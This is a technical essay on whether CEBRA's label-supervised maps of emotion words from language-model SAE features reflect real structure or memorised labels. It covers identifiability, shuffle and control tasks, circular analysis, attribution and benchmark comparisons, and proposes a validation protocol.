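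They also showed that the temperature can change the arrangement. For six categories in four dimensions, the two leading candidates among the arrangements that are optimal in the limit of zero temperature are a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite points, and two triangles at right angles to each other. The tetrahedron and pair have the lower loss at low temperatures, and the two triangles have the lower loss at high ones. The result also applies to the contrastive loss, which differs from the loss used in this comparison only by a constant once each category has collapsed to a single point. Changing the temperature can therefore change which categories are close together, as well as how tight the clusters look.

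### Which categories become neighbours

Suppose a map has collapsed each of its 26 equally large categories to a single point. Swapping joy with disgust, or rearranging the categories over the points in any other way, does not change the loss, because the set of points stays the same. The loss alone therefore does not put joy next to excitement, and several other things determine which categories are neighbours.

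The most informative influence on where categories sit is the overlap between their features, because placing easily confused categories side by side reduces the loss from the remaining errors. Suppose fear and anxiety are 43 degrees apart, and the encoder cannot distinguish some anxiety words from fear words, so it puts them at the fear point. At a temperature of 1, pairing one of these words with a correctly placed anxiety word adds about 0.27 more to the loss than if both were at the anxiety point. If the two categories were at opposite ends of the sphere, it would add 2 more.

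Words that belong to two categories have a similar effect. If a word list puts "awe" under both admiration and fear, the word has one feature vector and therefore one position, but half of its positives come from each category. Training pulls the word and both categories towards each other. The two emotions may then become neighbours because of how someone compiled the list, regardless of the language model's features.

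Category size affects distances in the map because CEBRA draws negatives from the whole dataset. A category with 600 words supplies six times as many negatives as one with 100, so training tends to leave more space around it. Two small categories can end up close together just because few negatives push them apart. The emotion categories differ enough in size for this to matter.

The map tends to preserve real similarity because the encoder is smooth. Even with random starting weights, a small network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so words that share many active features start near each other. Changing the weights of a shared feature then moves all of these words together. But where words end up also depends partly on the random starting weights. If joy and excitement are on opposite sides of a crowded sphere, bringing them together may mean moving one through several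 other categories, which raises the loss along the way.

*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether similar categories become neighbours by training an image classifier with a two-dimensional embedding on photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. The best arrangement puts the four categories at the corners of a square, and cats and dogs were at adjacent corners in all five runs. This is limited evidence. Cats and dogs are adjacent in two of the three ways to assign the categories to the corners, so five random assignments would give the same result 13% of the time.

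A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. Jiang and colleagues fixed the arrangement in advance and trained the network to fit it. Accuracy on new photographs was 89.95% when cats and dogs were at opposite corners, and 91.90% and 92.13% with the other two arrangements. Separating the similar categories made the task slightly harder.

A flexible network can learn almost any arrangement. In *Using predefined vector systems as latent space configuration*, Gabdullin (2025) gave each category of photographs a target position from a randomly shuffled list and trained networks to map the photographs to those positions. The training succeeded with both low- and high-dimensional embeddings, including on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The loss differs from CEBRA's, but the result shows that a network can separate categories well even when their neighbours are arbitrary.

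The map therefore reflects real similarity mainly when the encoder confuses similar items. Once an encoder has memorised every training word, it no longer confuses anxiety with fear, so placing them close together does not reduce its training loss. Some similarity may remain from early in training, before the encoder had memorised everything. The encoder for the emotion maps has far more weights than there are training words, so it could well memorise its data.

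Some evidence suggests that the contrastive loss makes memorising harder. Graf and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels and found that the number of steps needed to fit them grew much faster with the supervised contrastive loss than with an ordinary classification loss. Beyond 80% random labels, the contrastive version no longer reached zero training error within the available steps. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per category, while the emotion table averages 290 words per category. This leaves far fewer pairs to fit, so the obstacle is probably much smaller for emotion maps.

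### Agreement between runs

Training the encoder several times from different starting weights shows whether the same categories end up as neighbours each time. In some cases, theory guarantees that runs reaching the lowest loss will agree up to a known type of transformation, and the embedding is then called identifiable. This transformation is usually linear, so it can rotate, stretch and skew the map but cannot rearrange its points freely.

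Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved such a result for models that choose among candidates. The probability of candidate y for input x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f and g turn inputs and candidates into vectors. Suppose a second model, with f̃ and g̃, gives exactly the same probabilities. Dividing the probabilities of two candidates a and b cancels the normalising constant, and taking logarithms gives

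f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f̃(x)·(g̃(a) − g̃(b))

In three dimensions, three such pairs of candidates give three equations. If the three difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, then f(x) = A f̃(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

The diversity condition requires independent differences, which in three dimensions takes at least four categories. *All or None* (2024) gives an example where the condition fails because the three candidates have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose differences are all vertical. Adding any function of the input to the horizontal coordinate of f(x) leaves every probability the same, and no linear transformation can undo the change.

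The 26 categories provide enough candidates, but the other premise, that both models give the same probabilities, is much harder to meet. When Schneider and colleagues apply the theorem to CEBRA, they derive that premise by assuming that both runs reach the theoretical minimum of the loss, where every similarity matches the density ratio. No encoder can reach that minimum for 26 categories on a sphere in three dimensions. Two runs can then have the same loss but different similarities for particular pairs of words, and the theorem does not apply.

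Schneider and colleagues also prove agreement under a different diversity condition, which requires the log density ratio to vary smoothly in every dimension with the underlying variables that generate the data. With category labels, the ratio is constant within each category and jumps at the boundaries, so this condition fails too.

Two models can produce nearly identical probabilities from dissimilar embeddings. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models that have the same clusters in a different order. As the category vectors are made longer without changing direction, both models become more certain of the correct labels. The difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero, but their embeddings stay as different as before. When each input has only one label, both models can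 therefore have an arbitrarily small classification loss without being related by a linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial differences between the embeddings of some CIFAR-10 networks that performed about equally well.

Lowering the temperature in CEBRA has much the same effect as lengthening the category vectors, since it multiplies all the similarities. One emotion map could put joy next to excitement and another could put it next to disgust, and both could score well.

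Agreement between emotion maps therefore has to be measured. A linear transformation in three dimensions has nine numbers, enough to match the points of three categories exactly. If the same transformation also aligns the other 23, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shared words or unequal category sizes could still explain the agreement, because they are the same in every run. Measuring agreement on held-out words is a harder test, because the encoder cannot have memorised where they belong.

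Agreement was high in the data for which Schneider and colleagues designed the method. In recordings from four rats, CEBRA-Behaviour gave significantly more consistent maps than CEBRA-Time, t-SNE or UMAP. But the label there was the rat's position and running direction. Position is continuous, so it determines which parts of the track are close together in the ideal map, whereas emotion categories have no such built-in order.

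### Recovering the underlying variables

Two maps can agree perfectly and still be wrong about what generated the data. Schneider and colleagues address this in a separate proof. They assume that a recorded variable c and some unrecorded variables z together produce the data, and that different combinations of c and z never produce the same data. Under these assumptions, the map at the minimum of the loss recovers c up to shifts and linear transformations.

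The result also requires that the values of c cover their range uniformly and that the chance of drawing one value as a positive for another match the similarity measure. c must lie on a sphere if the similarity is cosine, or in a convex region, such as an interval or a solid ball, if it is based on distance. A valence rating is a point on an interval, so it fits a distance-based similarity better. CEBRA usually embeds data on a sphere, where the interval has to bend into an arc.

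Emotion categories meet neither condition on c, because the training labels treat them as 26 separate names, not as points on a sphere or in an interval. The theorem also does not cover recovering z, which the map discards. If the recorded variable is the emotion category, z includes whatever the category does not imply about a word's exact valence and arousal. The theory therefore does not predict that valence and arousal will appear as axes of the map. If they do, the explanation must lie in the features, the encoder or the make-up of the categories.

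### Density

A cluster's density is weak evidence of how similar its words were before mapping. Three hundred near-synonyms and three hundred very different words can each collapse to a single point. The tighter of two clusters may be easier for the encoder to separate from its neighbours, or may contain fewer ambiguous words. Lowering the temperature loosens both clusters. A large category also looks denser because it has more points in the same area.

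Continuous labels distort the map differently. Most negatives have common label values, so training pushes inputs with those values apart more strongly. If most words have middling valence ratings and CEBRA draws positives with the bell-curve rule, the middle of the scale tends to take up too much of the map and the extremes too little. This is why uniform coverage is one of the conditions for recovering a variable faithfully.

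### Spheres and flat pages

CEBRA's encoder gives every position a length of 1, so the points in a three-dimensional map lie on the surface of a ball and those in a two-dimensional map lie on a circle, even if the labels are random. Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle around the axes of valence and arousal, but the circular shape of a two-dimensional CEBRA map is not evidence for that arrangement, just as the ball shape is not evidence about emotion.

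The loss also favours spreading points evenly over the sphere. Evenly spread points vary equally along all three axes, so PCA on such a map would find three equally important dimensions. This could happen even if the emotions differed mostly along one line in the original features. The number of dimensions a map appears to need therefore depends partly on the number the researcher chose.

The loss depends on the angles between points, but a plot shows straight-line distances through the ball, which understate the largest separations. Two points 60 degrees apart are 1 unit apart in a straight line, and two opposite points, 180 degrees apart, are 2 units apart. The distance only doubles when the angle triples.

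Printing the sphere on a page adds further errors. If the picture leaves out depth, the points (0.1, 0, 0.99) and (0.1, 0, −0.99) land on the same spot, although they are nearly opposite on the sphere. Points near the edge also look crowded because the surface curves away from the viewer there. If the points are spread evenly over the sphere, half of them fall in the outer quarter of the disc's area, which can look like a ring of emotions around a sparse centre. Unrolling the sphere like a world map avoids the overlap but requires cutting the surface somewhere, and no flat map of a sphere can keep all distances in proportion. Distances and neighbours should therefore come from the original three coordinates, with the printed picture as an illustration.

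## Does the structure come from the network's features or from the labels?

### How many labellings can a linear boundary separate?

Even random labels are usually separable when a table has at least as many features as inputs. Counting the separable labellings shows how far this extends to tables with fewer features.

Take labels with only two values, such as fear and not fear. Three points in a plane can carry such labels in eight ways, and unless the points are all on one line, a straight line can separate the two groups every time. Four points can carry them in 16 ways, of which a line can separate 14. For six points the figure is 32 out of 64. Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For N points in d dimensions, the number of two-way labellings that a linear boundary can separate is

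2 [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula assumes general position, which means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of the points. If N is at most d + 1, the count includes every labelling. At N = 2(d + 1) it includes exactly half, and well below that it includes nearly all.

Three of Wu and colleagues' tables have more features than words: the English table for Llama and the two Chinese tables, which have 6,780 words with 7,947 features for Gemma and 16,886 for Llama. If the words are in general position, every two-way labelling of these three tables is separable. The English table for Gemma has fewer features (8,249) than words (9,215), but half of all labellings would still be separable at 16,500 words. At 9,215 words, the formula puts the share of inseparable labellings below one in 10^1,400.

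With 26 emotions, there are 26 two-way labellings to separate, one for each emotion against the rest. Where every two-way labelling is separable, a linear classifier could therefore sort the training words perfectly into 26 random categories. This is likely but not guaranteed for Gemma's English table, because most of the labellings counted split the words about evenly, whereas each emotion covers only a small share of the words.

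Sparse feature vectors may not be in general position. For example, two words with identical vectors and different labels are inseparable. If 2,000 of the words activated only 500 features, those words would span at most 500 dimensions, and a linear boundary could separate almost none of their random two-way labellings. The rank of the table, the number of linearly independent rows, gives a quick check. If the rank of the 9,215-word table were below about 4,600, a linear rule could not separate most random two-way labellings, though CEBRA's nonlinear encoder might still separate them. Sparsity can also make separation easier. If a word activates a feature that no other word activates, the classifier can always put that word on the correct side by adjusting the feature's weight, without affecting any other word.

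Other label-supervised methods have the same problem. In Lightrun's *Supervised dimesion reduction overfitting*, a user of supervised UMAP describes very clear separation between groups of random inputs.

### Shuffling labels and shuffling data

As a shuffle control, Schneider and colleagues retrained the encoder on their rat recordings after breaking the link between inputs and labels. They then tried to predict the rat's position from each map with a nearest-neighbour decoder, which predicts a point's label from the labels of the closest points. R² is 100% for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. It fell from 73.35% with the real labels to −49.90% with shuffled labels, and the median error rose from 5.8 cm to 44.7 cm. Guessing a random spot on the 160 cm track would give a median error of about 47 cm if the rat spent equal time everywhere,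 so the shuffled map was almost useless to the decoder.

Schneider and colleagues also compared the maps' shapes by counting connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. The map with real labels had the topology of a ring, as expected for a rat running up and down a track, while the map with shuffled labels had the topology of an evenly covered sphere. CEBRA-Time also produced a ring, even though it receives no position labels, which is the best evidence in the experiment that the ring comes from the recordings.

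Jake Graving (jgraving on GitHub) shuffled the neural data, left the labels intact, and reported that CEBRA still reached a low loss and high decoding accuracy, which seems to contradict this control. He used CEBRA's own code and its example data from rats and monkeys. The maps also remained highly consistent with those from the unshuffled data. Graving argued that this is expected of any sufficiently flexible encoder. He asked for a correction to the paper and an update to the software, or a retraction if the problem could not be fixed.

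He later corrected his post, writing that his original statements "overestimated the scope of the issue". The overfitting appeared only with small datasets, large models and long training, and users could detect it by monitoring the loss on held-out data. He also acknowledged that the published results came from held-out test sets and that the software already included validation tools.

According to Graving, CEBRA's demos now make validation more prominent, and its documentation has gained advice on best practices. The list of demos opens with a best-practices notebook. The documentation tells users to split their data and run shuffle controls, and suggests stopping earlier on small datasets. But it still recommends more hidden units when repeated runs disagree, which was one of Graving's complaints. A larger encoder may well give more consistent maps, but it can also memorise more.

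### Why both results can be right

The main distinction is between scores on training data and scores on held-out data. For 26 categories of equal size, the lowest possible training loss is the same for real and shuffled labels, because it depends only on how many inputs carry each label. An encoder with enough capacity can therefore reach about the same training loss with either set of labels.

An encoder that has memorised shuffled labels does worse on new words than a map that ignores the labels. The loss minus log n is 0 for the map. For the encoder, it is about +0.16 at a temperature of 1 and about +7.0 at 0.1 if the encoder scatters the new words evenly over the sphere.

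Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues (2025) prove in *Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* that memorisation is impossible with unlimited data, because the loss stays at log n if the labels are unrelated to the data. With unrelated labels, an input is equally likely to be drawn as a positive or a negative, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and no encoder can achieve a lower loss than a constant one. An earlier paper on the same method, *Identifiable attribution maps using regularized contrastive learning*, describes it as "unable to overfit to random training distributions". Graving's experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because his datasets were finite.

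For continuous labels, it may also matter whether the researcher shuffles the labels or the neural data. CEBRA usually samples positives in such a way that shuffling the rat's positions over time makes them nearly random, so the encoder has little to memorise. Shuffling the neural data, as Graving's test does, leaves the sequence of positions smooth, so each positive still has almost the same position label as its reference and the encoder has a precise target. Graving's test is therefore harsher than a label shuffle under this sampling rule.

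When the labels are categories and the encoder reads one row at a time, the two shuffles are equivalent, and the encoder can memorise the target that either one leaves. The emotion maps also come close to the conditions Graving identified, with long training and far more weights than words. Wu and colleagues describe no held-out words or shuffled refit for the CEBRA step in their methods, so the separation of the clusters does not show whether the encoder learned from the features or memorised the labels.

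### Control tasks

Researchers have studied the same problem in more detail for probes, which are small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task in which each distinct word is given a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

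They tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made memorisation much harder. Penalising large weights and using less training data could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and early stopping did not reliably help. CEBRA's defaults are 32 hidden units and no penalty on large weights, so a smaller encoder with a penalty is worth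 trying on a table of words.

Selectivity can also change which layer of a network looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify. The same could happen when researchers compare emotion maps from different layers.

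Control tasks need some adaptation for emotion maps. In Hewitt and Liang's data, many words occur in both the training and the test sentences, so memorising a word's tag also raises test accuracy. In a table with one row per word, held-out words never appear in training, and accuracy on their random labels should fall to chance. The control is then informative mainly about training words, where it measures how much the encoder can memorise. If a researcher instead collected feature vectors for each word in many sentences, they would have to split the data by word, because splitting by sentence would make memorisation look like generalisation.

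*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the network's activity cannot contain random labels and that any success on the control task must therefore come from the probe. If the activity identifies each word, it also contains the information needed to look up a label for that word. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

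An encoder that fits shuffled emotion labels may do so by using information in the features that identifies each word. If so, the gap between real and shuffled training scores reflects how much easier the real labels are to learn, rather than how much emotion information the features contain.

### What a shuffle should leave intact

A complete shuffle can be too weak a baseline. Glushanina, McCleod and colleagues (2025), in *Dyadic Neural Dynamics*, applied CEBRA to electrical brain recordings from eight pairs of people. One person in each pair told personal stories while the other listened, and then they switched roles. With a separate label for each pair and speaking order, making 16 equal categories, the goodness of fit was 3.13 bits out of a possible 4. Shuffling either the recordings or the labels reduced it to 0.

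However, Glushanina and colleagues also tried 30 equally spaced arbitrary labels and got a fit of 2.71. A likely reason is that moments close together in a recording resemble each other, because they come from the same people and electrodes and because signals often drift slowly over a session. An encoder can use any of these cues to identify a stretch of the recording, even if its label means nothing. A complete shuffle scatters every label across all the recordings, which removes these cues along with any effect of social role. The drop to 0 therefore shows that the signals are related to the labels in some way, but not that the relation concerns speaking or listening.

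The fit also fell sharply on new people. With just two labels, for the first and second half of the conversation, it was 0.99 out of a possible 1 bit. When Glushanina and colleagues trained on all but one pair and tested on the remaining one, the mean fit fell to 0.31 for all-female pairs and 0.13 for mixed pairs, and three of the seven held-out pairs had average scores below zero. Decoding accuracy was still 96% and 85%, so some information carried over even where the map as a whole fitted poorly.

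A better control shuffles labels only among examples that share the same value of a known confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

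For emotion words, the nuisance variable might be part of speech, frequency or number of tokens. If the fear list contained more nouns than the joy list, features for grammar would help to separate the two. Shuffling emotion labels across all words would remove this relation between emotion and grammar, and the real map would outperform the control because of grammar. Shuffling labels only among words with the same part of speech, similar frequency and the same number of tokens preserves the relation. Related forms such as "joyful" and "joyfully" should be shuffled as a unit, because their features are probably similar and they usually belong to the same emotion.

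### Circular analysis

Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, described a more general mistake, also known as double dipping, of using the same data to select something and then to test it. The selection makes the result look stronger than it is, or even creates it. The CEBRA documentation warns against one form of this mistake. If a user trains an encoder on all the labels and then splits the finished map into training and test points for a decoder, the test is not independent, because the test points' labels have already helped to determine their positions. The user has to split the data before training the encoder. With CEBRA-Time, splitting later is less of a problem because the encoder never receives the labels.

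Circularity can also arise before anyone draws a map. Wu and colleagues, who had selected up to ten words for each emotion based on their similarity to its name, tested whether emotions form clusters in the original feature space. They compared three measures of clustering, including a classifier's accuracy on held-out words, with their values after 1,000 shuffles of the cluster labels. This test has the advantage of avoiding CEBRA's encoder completely. But if it used the selected words, as the UMAP plots alongside it did, the result is partly due to the selection, because ten words chosen for their similarity to "fear" will tend to be similar to each other even if the pool they came from was random.

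Shuffling the labels after the selection does not correct for this, because the shuffled groups never went through a selection of their own. A fairer control would first randomly reassign the associated words to emotion names, then select the ten most similar words for each name, and then measure the clustering.

Using the same words to choose the features for the large maps is probably a smaller problem, because the English table for Gemma still contains about half of the SAE's 16,384 features. But it is easy to avoid by setting the test words aside first.

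### A protocol for testing a map

These points suggest the following procedure for a table of words:

1. Group related word forms and set aside about a fifth of the groups as test words, before selecting features.
2. Set aside some of the remaining words for validation. Train on the rest, plot the loss for both sets, and use the validation words to choose the temperature, the number of hidden units and the stopping point.
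3. Repeat the training with at least five sets of random starting weights.
4. Shuffle the labels among comparable words and repeat every step that uses labels, including the selection of features and settings.
5. Run a method without labels on the same features.
6. Score the test words once all the choices are final.

The split between training and test data should be random within each category. The quick-start example in the CEBRA documentation trains on the first 80% of rows and tests on the rest, with a comment that this may not suit every dataset. In a table sorted by emotion, this split would leave several emotions out of training. A random fifth of the 9,215 English words would be 1,843 test words, or about 71 per emotion.

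If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the encoder has started to memorise. The training loss alone isn't enough to detect this, even if it levels off smoothly.

The number of shuffled refits limits how small the p-value can be. If the real map scores better than all 19 refits, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 refits, which is a lot of training, although an encoder this small takes little compute to train compared with a language model.

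Agreement between runs also needs to be compared with agreement between runs on shuffled data. The iTuna tutorial trains five encoders, checks their agreement on training and validation data, and treats a score above 0.9 as generally reliable. But Graving's maps of shuffled data were also highly consistent, probably because continuous labels alone determine the ideal shape of the map. Category labels don't determine that shape, so refits on shuffled data may agree less. Agreement on test words is informative to the extent that it exceeds agreement among the shuffled refits.

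If a method without labels also groups words by emotion, the labels can't have created the grouping. Not finding the grouping this way is weaker evidence that the labels created it, because larger differences between the words may hide it. Methods without labels also need held-out data, because Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?* that contrastive training can overfit even without labels.

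A good score on test words would show that the features contain information about emotion categories that generalises to new words, but not whether the distances between categories come from the features. Leaving a whole category out of training is one way to test this. If the encoder is trained without any nostalgia words, no label indicates where nostalgia belongs. If new nostalgia words then repeatedly land between joy and sadness, their features must be at least partly responsible.

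### Tracing positions back to features

Held-out tests don't show which features determine a word's position. xCEBRA, a method by Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, addresses this question for time series. It assumes that a few underlying variables z produce the observed features x through an unknown function, x = g(z). To find which features depend on which variables, it estimates the Jacobian of g, a table of slopes showing how much each feature changes with a small change in each variable. A zero means that the feature does not respond to that variable.

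The encoder f maps features to positions, and its slopes can be misleading about how strongly each feature depends on a variable. Suppose two features always equal the same variable, so x₁ = x₂ = z. The encoder could output x₁, x₂ or 3x₁ − 2x₂, and the positions would be the same. The slopes would be (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2), although both features depend on z equally. xCEBRA adds a penalty on large slopes to the contrastive loss. Of all the encoders that output z, (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the smallest squared slopes, and it gives both features a slope of 1/2.

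The method then inverts the encoder's Jacobian, a step called the Inverted Neuron Gradient. Suppose a feature x₁ responds to both fear and word length, and another feature x₂ responds only to length:

x₁ = fear + length

x₂ = length

To recover fear, the encoder has to compute x₁ − x₂. The slope for x₂ is −1, so the length feature would appear important for fear in an ordinary gradient. If the encoder also outputs length, its Jacobian has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The inverse has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which correctly show that x₁ depends on both variables and x₂ only on length.

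There are usually more features than variables, so xCEBRA uses the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to tables that are not square. Suppose the encoder f recovers the variables z up to an invertible linear transformation L, so that f(g(z)) = Lz. By the chain rule, the Jacobians of f and g satisfy J_f J_g = L. The solution with the smallest slopes is J_f = L J_g⁺, where ⁺ means the pseudo-inverse. Its own pseudo-inverse is J_g L⁻¹, which is the table the method is meant to find, J_g, with its columns mixed by L⁻¹. The embedding must therefore keep fear and length in different dimensions to separate them. On synthetic data with known connections, xCEBRA recovered those connections better than earlier attribution methods.

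For an emotion map, such a table could help explain what separates joy from fear. If the features responsible mostly activate on danger and loss, that would support an emotional interpretation. If they mostly respond to word endings, the labels probably coincide with a difference in grammar. Features that activate on only one training word would suggest memorisation.

However, the guarantees do not apply to a three-dimensional map of SAE features. The theory requires the embedding to recover all the underlying variables, and three dimensions are unlikely to be enough for a vocabulary of thousands of words. In the example with fear and length, an encoder that outputs only fear has the single row (1, −1), whose pseudo-inverse (0.5, −0.5) wrongly connects the length feature to fear. SAE features also jump from zero to above their threshold, so the slope at zero describes a small change that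 never happens.

The features that xCEBRA picks out would therefore be candidates to test. One test is to set them to zero in held-out words and run the words through the encoder again. If this moves the words much further than zeroing equally common features chosen at random, the encoder relies on the candidates to place the words.

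## When do labels give a better map than PCA, t-SNE or UMAP?

Labels help most when the features contain the difference of interest but other differences are larger. They are a poor choice for finding out whether a network's features group words by emotion, because training on the labels produces that grouping whether or not the features already have it. Most real cases fall between these two, and the published comparisons don't settle them as clearly as their statistics suggest.

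### Distances between sparse vectors

t-SNE and UMAP both start by listing each input's nearest neighbours. Liu (2024), in *Curvature Augmented Manifold Embedding and Learning*, compared the equations of several such methods and concluded that, once the neighbours are known, the exact distances in the original space seem to matter little. A good map of words therefore depends on whether the nearest words are really related.

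Sparse feature vectors make this harder. Suppose every word activates 100 of an SAE's 16,384 features, chosen at random and each with strength 1. Two words then share 100 × 100 / 16,384 = 0.61 features on average, and 54% of pairs share none. The squared distance between two words is 200 minus twice the number of shared features, so the distance is 14.14 for a pair that shares none and 14.07 for a pair that shares one. Even a pair that shares 20 features is only 11% closer than a pair that shares none.

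Small differences in distance can still be enough, because a neighbour list depends only on the order of the distances. UMAP also amplifies small differences by subtracting the distance to the closest neighbour before it weights the others. In a table of 9,215 random words, a given word would share four or more features with about 30 others, and five or more with only three or four. A word that shared 20 features with it would stand out clearly. But UMAP lists 15 neighbours by default, so if a word has few close relatives in the table, chance matches fill the remaining places.

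Real activations also differ in strength. If two words share no features, the squared distance between their activation vectors is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, so the nearest unrelated word is the one with the weakest activations. Cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, avoids this problem.

PCA has a different weakness. It favours common features. A feature that activates on half of the 9,215 words has about eight times the variance of an equally strong feature that activates on 300, so a feature for nouns could easily outweigh one for fear.

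The best argument for labels is that they can link related words that share no features. If an SAE splits fear across several features, "dread" may activate one and "panic" another, so the raw distance between the two words is as large as between unrelated words. An encoder trained on labels can learn that either feature indicates fear. Wu and colleagues say they used CEBRA-Behaviour because their feature vectors are high-dimensional and sparse.

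UMAP can still connect "dread" and "panic" without labels, through a third word, such as "terror", that activates the features of both words. Researchers can also compare the SAE's reconstructions, W_dec z, instead of the feature vectors z. Suppose "dread" and "panic" each activate a single feature, and the directions of these two features have a cosine of 0.8. The words' feature vectors have a cosine of 0, but their reconstructions have a cosine of 0.8. A UMAP map of the reconstructions would therefore be a stronger baseline for judging a label-supervised map than a UMAP map of the feature vectors.

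### What CEBRA's benchmarks compared

Schneider and colleagues first tested CEBRA on synthetic data, where they knew the true points that each method should recover. They drew a number c uniformly between 0 and 2π, then drew a two-dimensional point from a normal distribution centred on (c, 2 sin c). A randomly initialised, invertible neural network turned each point into firing rates for 100 simulated neurons, and random noise turned the rates into spike counts. The resulting dataset had 15,000 rows and 100 columns. They scored each method by the R² of a linear regression between its map and the true points. Over 100 runs, CEBRA-Behaviour scored significantly higher than t-SNE, UMAP and two methods built for neural recordings, pi-VAE and autoLFADS.

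CEBRA-Behaviour had a large advantage over t-SNE and UMAP, which had no labels. Its label was c, which nearly determines the answer. Plotting (c, sin c) for every row, without using the neurons, would give an R² of about 0.90 and miss only the scatter around the curve. The comparison therefore shows that CEBRA makes good use of a very informative label, but not that it finds structure better than t-SNE or UMAP.

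The comparison with pi-VAE is fairer because pi-VAE also uses labels, and the synthetic data follow a method from pi-VAE's developers. The preprint by Schneider and colleagues adds versions of these data with other kinds of noise, and CEBRA's scores were higher and less variable than pi-VAE's on all of them.

The second benchmark measured agreement between the four rats' maps, which was highest for CEBRA-Behaviour. Each rat had different neurons recorded, so Schneider and colleagues matched the maps by location. They divided the track into 100 bins for each running direction, averaged the map positions in each bin, and used linear regression to predict one rat's averages from another's. They also tuned the competing methods, and for UMAP they tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one whose repeated runs agreed best.

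But a method could get perfect agreement between all four rats without using the neural data, by mapping each location on the track to a fixed point. Training pushes CEBRA-Behaviour towards such a map, while t-SNE and UMAP make their maps without location data, which is used only to score them.

Decoding gives better evidence. CEBRA-Behaviour decoded the rat's position with a median error of 5.8 cm, compared with 11 cm for an improved version of pi-VAE and the 12 cm reported by pi-VAE's developers. In a monkey reaching for targets, a 16-dimensional CEBRA map trained on hand position recovered the hand's path in held-out trials with an R² of 88%. The improved pi-VAE reached 82%, and a linear regression on all the neurons reached 74%. The regression was also trained on hand position, so labels alone can't explain CEBRA's lead over it.

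CEBRA-Time found the same ring without position labels and decoded position better than PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and autoLFADS. But it uses the time order of the recordings, which PCA, t-SNE and UMAP ignore. Its success suggests that strong structure will appear without labels. It does not suggest that a contrastive method would beat UMAP on a list of words, which has no time order.

Unsupervised and label-supervised maps of emotion words have not been compared under the same conditions. Wu and colleagues ran UMAP on the core word sets, which have at most ten words per emotion, and found clusters with overlapping, diffuse boundaries. Their CEBRA maps show more distinct clusters but cover 9,215 English words, so the difference could come from the labels, the method or the choice of words. Running UMAP on the full list with the same features would be an easy way to improve the comparison.

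### A benchmark with category labels

Position on a track is a continuous label, unlike an emotion category. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison because three of its eight decoding tasks use category labels. The benchmark is built on recordings from 139 mice, which saw a striped patch on one side of a screen and turned a wheel to move it to the centre. In the three tasks, called sequence-level, each one-second window of brain activity has a single label: whether the mouse got a reward, which way it chose to turn the wheel, or which of five contrast levels the patch had.

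Andre and colleagues trained a separate CEBRA model for each recording session and then trained a small network to predict the label from the resulting positions. The test data were the last 40% of trials in each session. These are the balanced accuracies, which give each category equal weight:

| Task | CEBRA | Linear model | Small neural network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 78.0% | 81.3% | 87.7% | 50% |
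| Choice | 52.1% | 61.4% | 63.6% | 50% |
| Contrast | 19.8% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 20% |

CEBRA did worse than a plain linear model on all three, and on choice and contrast it was close to guessing. Contrast was hard for every method, but the other models' results show that CEBRA's maps lost most of the information about choice in the recordings. CEBRA beat the linear model on four of the five tasks that track a continuous quantity, such as paw speed.

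The scores don't isolate the effect of labels, because Andre and colleagues used validation data to choose among the label-supervised, time-based and hybrid modes for each task and session. They report that the label-supervised mode was "often detrimental for sequence-level tasks", while the hybrid mode tended to do better on continuous tasks.

Memorisation is a plausible cause, because the benchmark has only about 270 training windows per session for 1,490 recorded units. The network that takes the map as input would then train on positions that look far more informative than they are. Any emotion map that hasn't been tested on held-out words could have the same problem.

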